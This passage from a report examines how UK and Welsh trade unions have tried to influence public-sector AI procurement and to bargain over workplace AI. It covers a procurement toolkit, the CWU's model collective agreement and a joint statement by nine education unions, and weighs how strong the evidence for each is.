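Public bodies buy many of their AI systems from outside suppliers, and a contract can settle much about how a system will work before staff see it. In October 2024, Connected by Data held a workshop in Cardiff on how unions could influence these purchases. This led to a 12-page toolkit, produced with TUC Cymru, for procurement staff, managers who commission services, and union representatives. In *Toolkit*, Cantwell-Corn calls procurement a "powerful lever" for fair work and better public services. The toolkit covers four stages of a purchase, plus an oversight function, and aims to give workers a voice throughout.

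Involvement has to start before a public body signs a contract, because it loses leverage over the supplier afterwards. The council's guidance gives union representatives a right to inspect a system after it goes live, but it also acknowledges that suppliers may treat the workings of their products as commercially sensitive, so a supplier could refuse access unless the contract provides for it. Without suitable terms, the supplier could also refuse or charge for changes that staff want later, and could refuse to let the public body leave the contract if the system works badly.

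Procurement law has become stronger since Connected by Data wrote the toolkit. From 25 March 2026, new duties under the 2023 Act require public bodies to buy in a socially responsible way, set objectives for doing so and publish a strategy. These duties applied immediately to all procurement by the bodies listed in the Act, according to the Welsh Government's *SPPP Act Part 3 Implementation Considerations* (2026). Ministers can now investigate how a body buys and demand documents from it. Because fair work is part of the well-being goals behind the duties, a union can argue that a body should consider how an AI system will affect the people who use it, but this does not give the union a right to be involved in the purchase.

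### The legal aid figure

The toolkit's cautionary example, also used in the TUC's 2025 strategy, is the Legal Aid Agency's automated payment system. Errors reportedly rose from 3% to 19%, but the source for this figure is much weaker than its repeated use suggests.

According to Connected by Data's *What happens when workers are ignored during digital transformation?*, the system accepted some barristers' claims without question, which led to overpayments. The case study puts the error rate at 19% "at one point", which may have been a peak rather than the normal rate. It cites no official source for the figure but quotes an agency employee who was also a union representative.

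The earliest mention of the figure seems to be from the first Wales TUC workshop. G, a civil servant whose department paid fees to outside professionals, said the automated system had "a fault rate of 19%", compared with 3% for payments that staff entered by hand. The write-up does not name the department, but it was very likely the Legal Aid Agency, because the numbers match. G was comparing two ways of making payments, not error rates before and after automation.

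The agency's own reports do not settle whether the 19% figure is right. The Legal Aid Agency (2021) put its overall net error rate below 1% for 2020–21, but that rate covers the whole agency, and one type of payment could have a much higher one. The 19% is therefore best read as a well-placed employee's testimony. G may have seen internal figures and be right, and the complaint that managers ignored case workers does not depend on the exact number.

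The case also does not fit Wales well, because the Legal Aid Agency belongs to the UK's Ministry of Justice and neither the Welsh guidance nor the Welsh procurement duties would have bound it. Even in a devolved body, the guidance might not have covered software for paying barristers, because it is about managing staff. The toolkit is more useful here because it applies to any digital or AI system.

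### Use of the documents, and a new government

Ministers promised to promote the guidance and embed it in workplaces, while the Workforce Partnership Council said only that it "may" evaluate how well employers were following it. Evidence that a public body has applied either document is hard to find. The guidance describes union involvement in Caerphilly and a project in Neath Port Talbot in which staff helped design software for repetitive personnel work, but both examples predate the guidance.

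In November 2026, TUC Cymru published the report *Worker-centred technology* after a workshop with 20 union representatives. According to Shipton (2026), in *Employees must have a say before AI is introduced to workplaces*, TUC Cymru complained that employers often leave workers out of discussions about introducing AI. It had reported much the same thing nearly three years earlier. The complaint gives no sign that the problem has gone away, but it does not prove that public bodies have ignored the guidance, because it was about workplaces generally and the guidance never applied to private firms.

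The previous Welsh Government planned to go further. In its *AI Plan for Wales*, it promised to use the guidance to embed responsible AI and to keep an up-to-date register of AI systems across the public sector. The register would let unions see which systems other employers were using and make it easier to check whether those employers had consulted anyone.

Wales elected a new government in May 2026. The new First Minister, Rhun ap Iorwerth, told TUC Cymru's congress that month that he wanted workers' voices in policymaking "from the outset". The Welsh Government's *First Minister’s vision for “new era of co-operation” with trade unions* includes procurement in this programme and renews the commitment to social partnership, but does not mention AI.

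In September, the government agreed to give data and expertise to Cosine, a London company, to improve how its AI model handles Welsh. This followed a similar deal with OpenAI two years earlier (Peters, 2026, *Wales is trying to teach AI to speak Welsh. Again*). The agreement could affect translators like D, whose work had already become mostly editing. The Workforce Partnership Council's working group had warned in 2024 that automation could have wider implications for translators. The guidance it later produced would give them little help, because a translation tool changes their work but doesn't manage them.

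## Preparing unions to bargain over AI

The TUC's draft law and the Welsh guidance both depend on union representatives who can question an employer about an AI system and know what to ask for. Many unions had too few of these representatives. In 2025, Connected by Data began two programmes to prepare more, first with the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and then with nine education unions.

### Why more training was needed

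According to the TUC's evaluation of the education programme, there had already been many policy ideas, reports and conferences on AI, but unions still lacked the capacity to sustain the momentum that "makes negotiations powerful". Connected by Data thought much of the existing training was too general for people to apply at work. For example, a representative might learn what machine learning is but not how to respond when a manager proposes software that scores phone calls.

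The Welsh research had found a similar problem. Computer Weekly reported that unions outside manufacturing were further behind in technical expertise and negotiating tactics. In July 2024, Wales TUC and Connected by Data held an online workshop to plan better courses. Cantwell-Corn (2024) wrote in *Scoping training needs on AI for trade unionists in Wales* that training should suit each sector and connect AI to subjects that unions already negotiate over, such as pay, equality, and health and safety. This seems sensible, since a representative who has spent years challenging unsafe workloads can use many of the same arguments against a target set by software.

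Members were in an even weaker position. The CWU's *T&FS* page reports that, in a 2024 survey of the union's telecoms and financial services members, 79.3% were unaware of new technology at work and their ability to challenge it, and 87% did not know what data their employer collected about them. Only 5% had ever tried to find out how a particular technology worked.

Both programmes used action learning, in which participants study a problem, act on it in their own organisation and report back to the group. An ordinary course might only explain what a risk assessment is, whereas in action learning a union officer might then ask an employer for one and tell the group a month later what happened. The method suits bargaining because negotiators can learn how an employer will react only by trying, but it depends on busy people doing the work between meetings.

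### The CWU programme

The CWU had an urgent reason to take part. In May 2023, the telecoms company BT announced plans to cut up to 55,000 jobs by the end of the decade. The Morning Star reported that up to a fifth of the cuts would come from customer services as generative AI came into use. In *Building worker power on AI with the Communications Workers Union*, Cantwell-Corn calls this "an aggressive strategy to cut jobs through AI automation". That fairly describes the plans for customer services, but most of the cuts were to come from elsewhere in the company.

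Connected by Data ran five monthly workshops for the union in the first half of 2025. The CWU says that 25 full-time officials took part, from its national teams and the executive of its telecoms and financial services section, and that senior leaders were actively involved. Cantwell-Corn, however, says the group included elected members as well as full-time staff.

The CWU also says it had identified more than 40 systems in use. It gives this number as a reason for needing a strategy, so the workshops may not have uncovered all of them.

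The officials worked on building their own knowledge of AI, developing the union's demands and finding ways to involve members. The demands were to go into a model collective agreement, a template for the union to take to each employer. A template saves a lot of work because the section bargains with at least 28 employers, according to *Change and renewal heading into 2025* (Rose, 2024).

### What the model agreement asks for

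The CWU wants the agreement to cover six subjects:

- transparency about AI systems
- compulsory algorithmic impact assessments, which the employer would share with the union
- job security
- redeployment and training in new skills
- data rights, ethical use and limits on surveillance
- redress, human control, accountability and protection from discrimination

The demands for transparency and impact assessments, if met, would give the union much of the information that the TUC's draft law would require. The model agreement borrows the draft law's risk assessment, the WAIRA.

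Job security and redeployment clauses go further than the draft law, which would probably not cover a chatbot that replaces call-centre staff. A job security clause might rule out compulsory redundancies, and a redeployment clause might require the company to retrain those staff for other work.

The demand on data and surveillance builds on limits the CWU had already won on driver safety data. The last group of demands is for people badly affected by a system. For example, an engineer who received an automated warning might be able to have a manager reconsider it.

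More broadly, the union also demands worker voice at every level of decisions about technology, robust safeguards, and a "fair share" of the benefits of AI. The last demand could matter most in a call centre. If a chatbot handles a fifth of the calls, the company can employ fewer people or give the same people shorter hours, and the union wants to be able to negotiate over which.

The strongest provision is a joint committee with equal numbers of union and management representatives. According to Cantwell-Corn, the employer could not buy or deploy any high-risk AI system without the union's explicit agreement. This would give the union a veto, which the TUC's draft law does not provide.

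The veto's scope would depend on the definition of "high-risk". Cantwell-Corn writes of high-risk systems that affect employees, which could include the chatbot. If negotiators copied the definition in the TUC's draft law, the chatbot might again be excluded.

Connected by Data brought together academics, lawyers and trade unionists to examine a draft of the agreement. They asked whether the committee could undermine the union's independence, what would happen in a deadlock, and how union representatives would get the resources to take part on equal terms. The worry about independence is serious because a member disciplined as a result of a monitoring system her union had approved might reasonably wonder whose side her representative was on. A deadlock would leave the employer without its system, so most employers would probably want an arbitrator or the final say.

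The group also role-played a negotiation to learn which clauses employers would resist most, and separated the union's "red lines" from demands it could trade away. Even a signed agreement would normally not be legally binding, so the veto would last only as long as the employer respected it or the union could put pressure on the employer.

### Reaching members

In the second phase, the CWU adapted the material for a wider group. Several dozen representatives and members attended five sessions on what AI is, its effects on work, the systems in members' own workplaces, how much control workers have over those systems, and what might come next. Cantwell-Corn led the first two sessions and CWU officers led the rest. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Hudson (2025) announced hour-long sessions on 13 and 20 November 2025 to all CWU representatives. These were probably the two that Cantwell-Corn led,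 since the subjects match.

The handover to CWU officers is a good sign because it means the union could run at least some of the training without Connected by Data.

The union also tried to reach members who would never attend a course. It devoted a June 2025 episode of its online programme to AI, and held what Connected by Data calls "AI Action Weeks" and the CWU calls an "AI Awareness Week". The CWU plans more of these weeks. It wants members to report concerns and join campaigns to give it more leverage in negotiations.

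In Wales, the union surveyed members and held drop-in sessions. Two of its activists described this work to other unions in March 2026, and CWU (2026) reports that delegates asked how to tell whether a performance management system used AI. Their question suggests that active trade unionists were still unsure how to identify the systems they were supposed to negotiate over.

### Whether any employer has signed

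No employer appears to have signed the model agreement by December 2026. At the end of Cantwell-Corn's account of the second phase, the union is still looking ahead to negotiations with several employers. The CWU's page lists a negotiating framework for each company among the things still to do.

Later announcements don't mention an agreement either. CWU Eastern No5 Branch's *CWU Tech / UTAW* (2026) reproduces an October circular about the union's recent work on AI, including conference motions and an inquiry by tech workers. Connected by Data's list of its work with unions included no signed agreement as of late October. Both organisations would have good reason to announce one. An employer may have quietly accepted a clause or two, but a union veto over AI at a company like BT would be hard to miss.

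Partnership on AI's *These 3 agreements secured AI protections for 30,000 union workers* describes three unions elsewhere, in different industries and countries, that have already won protections for their members. It advises unions to build on existing labour law and earlier technology agreements, even where they cannot block AI outright. The CWU could do this at Royal Mail, where its 2020 agreement already deals with technology. Adding to that agreement might be easier than persuading an employer to accept a veto, though it would achieve less.

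BT cut almost 8,000 more jobs between the end of March and early November 2026, according to *BT sheds nearly another 8,000 jobs as cost-cutting helps boost earnings* (Williams, 2026). These cuts were part of a general programme to reduce costs, so the figure does not measure jobs lost to AI.

### Nine education unions

The Ford Foundation funded the second programme, which ran from September 2025 to April 2026. Eighteen national officers took part, two from each of nine unions. Between them, the unions represent teachers, lecturers, school leaders, support staff and educational psychologists. Some officers support local representatives and members, while others write policy.

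The education unions had already begun to work together on AI and had asked the TUC for help. The organisers wanted the unions to cooperate, agree on the main issues, develop a bargaining strategy, form links with researchers and campaigners, and influence government policy.

The programme consisted of seven monthly workshops. The first covered the strengths and weaknesses of the union movement, and the second covered education policy. At the third, officers heard from a director of the AI company Faculty and worked on a joint statement. Rebecca Eynon, an Oxford professor, and Eric Rader, an activist in an American teachers' union, joined the fourth workshop, which was about collective bargaining. At the fifth, an adviser to the Department for Education spoke about policies for schools and the trusts that run them. The sixth covered AI in the government's Schools White Paper, and at the seventh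 the group evaluated the programme.

### The joint statement

The unions published their statement on 16 January 2026. Ten unions signed it, the nine in the programme and UCAC, a Welsh teachers' union. The TUC's *An urgent call for educator voice in AI and EdTech* accepts that AI and education technology can "complement human-centred education", but says they cannot solve problems such as underfunding and teacher shortages. It calls for educators to have a say at four stages.

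When governments make policy, the unions want early and continuing consultation and "genuine representation and decision-making power". They want technology companies to involve educators and unions while they are still designing products.

When a school, college or university chooses a system, staff should have the time, support and authority to select or reject it. The unions want to help write local policies through collective bargaining and procurement. The TUC's press release uses the slightly softer phrase "being consulted on procurement".

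Educators should lead a system's introduction and keep control of teaching decisions once it is in use. They should also be able to pause or end its use if there are strong concerns. Evaluations should consider workload, inclusion, pupils' well-being and relationships between staff and students, as well as learning.

The right to reject or stop a system is a substantial demand, but the statement does not specify who would decide if a head teacher wanted the software and the staff did not. It also includes no specific demands on pay or job losses. The CWU's model agreement is closer to something an employer could sign, while the education statement is mainly a platform for lobbying.

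To accompany the statement, the TUC commissioned a Survation poll of 1,251 parents. Among those with a child in school or college, 80% trusted educators to make decisions about AI in education. When asked who should have the most weight in those decisions, 38% put educators first, compared with 18% for government and 7% for education technology companies. These results support giving teachers a say, but they are weaker evidence for involving unions, because a parent can trust her child's teacher without wanting the school to negotiate with the NEU.

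The TUC reports that the statement informed work with the Department for Education, "fed directly" into responses to government consultations and became the basis of several unions' submissions. Its influence is difficult to trace because the evaluation does not name the consultations or identify any policy that changed as a result. The unions probably used the statement in their responses to the Schools White Paper, since the sixth workshop helped them align those responses.

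In *Ten lessons on public sector AI from our work with education unions*, Tennison (2026) mentions that the government has committed to designing AI tutoring systems with teachers. This is close to one of the statement's demands, but she doesn't claim that the unions won this commitment.

### What the evaluation found

The organisers collected feedback through a survey at the start, individual interviews after the third workshop, and a workshop and questionnaire at the end. They evaluated the programme themselves. Connected by Data's page for the TUC report lists Tennison as the author.

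Participants consistently said they had gained knowledge and confidence. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because people tend to speak well of a course they have spent seven months on, and someone can feel confident without being able to negotiate well.

Reports of changes inside unions are more useful because an outsider could check them. One officer became an education team's first AI lead. Another said that the project had brought together expertise from different departments. The evaluation's summary says that several unions "restructured internally", but the published quotations seem to describe smaller changes. One participant said that their union still had to decide who "owns" AI.

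All nine unions had some work under way by the end, including guidance for negotiators, training materials and negotiations with governments. One officer was drafting principles that could later support a "bargaining toolkit".

The evaluation is most convincing about what went wrong, because the organisers had no reason to exaggerate it. The group did not manage to agree on a full common approach to bargaining. Officers often did little between workshops because they had other responsibilities. The organisers encouraged them to report on their actions but did not require it, and without those reports action learning becomes much more like an ordinary course.

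The organisers' main explanation is a trade-off between breadth and depth. Covering many subjects helped unions develop a more comprehensive approach, but each workshop moved on before the group could explore any subject in depth. Concentrating on bargaining would have produced more momentum but left out other issues. For future programmes, they suggest covering fewer topics or allowing more time, and setting firmer expectations about what participants do between sessions.

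A comparison with the CWU seems to support this. The CWU made its bargaining agenda one of three main tasks and got as far as a draft agreement. The education programme gave bargaining one full workshop and part of another, and produced a general statement. But the CWU had an easier task. In a school, the head teacher who buys software to arrange cover for absent staff may belong to a different union from the teaching assistants whose hours it changes. Schools also have many employers, especially in England, where councils are responsible for some schools and academy trusts run others. Even seven workshops on bargaining alone might not have produced terms that suited everyone.

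### Disagreement over AI

Differences over AI itself made it even harder to agree on a common position. One participant wanted unions to challenge the idea that AI can improve public services and drive economic growth. Another saw a "lack of leadership within the unions" on a common political agenda, and didn't think the TUC should necessarily provide it. Union members also disagree about AI. Tennison describes some public sector workers as enthusiasts who try AI where it is unproven, some as willing to use it with support, and others as convinced that it is immoral and that they should resist it.

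The wider union movement is just as divided. Community joined a Google pilot to promote the use of AI. Google's *Community Union is bringing AI’s benefits to the nation’s workers* says the union "believes strongly" in AI's potential to improve jobs. In 2026, the Scottish TUC considered a motion that unions should oppose AI that "does not improve the lives and long-term prospects of workers" (STUC, *AI & Workplace Protection*, 2026). The CWU's tech workers warned in their inquiry of work "made worse in every way by AI".

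Unions find it easier to agree that workers should have a say. In its motion to the 2026 TUC Congress, the CWU asked for unions to take part in government decisions on AI and for stronger enforcement against employers. In the TUC's *Motion 61 AI for the benefit of workers and society*, UNISON proposed adding a legal duty on public bodies to disclose their use of AI and consult unions before deploying it. The NEU wanted a critical evaluation of AI's effect on the skills people need for learning. Congress then unanimously passed a combined motion on AI.

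That agreement is useful for lobbying, but it doesn't determine what a negotiator should ask for. An officer whose members want AI to reduce their marking will seek training and time to learn the software. If half the members think AI has no place in a classroom, she may also need to seek a right to refuse it, and she has to decide which demand she would give up first.

### After the workshops

The education group planned to continue without the programme, and two unions volunteered to chair future meetings. The group's priorities were more work on bargaining, joint positions on procurement and on the commercial use of education, and practical tools for representatives. The TUC said it was exploring new action learning groups and more training for union staff. Cantwell-Corn, who by then worked for the TUC, was well placed to help with both.

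Connected by Data turned to campaigning for public sector workers to have a say in the government's plans for AI. Its list of union projects in late October included no further workshop programme.
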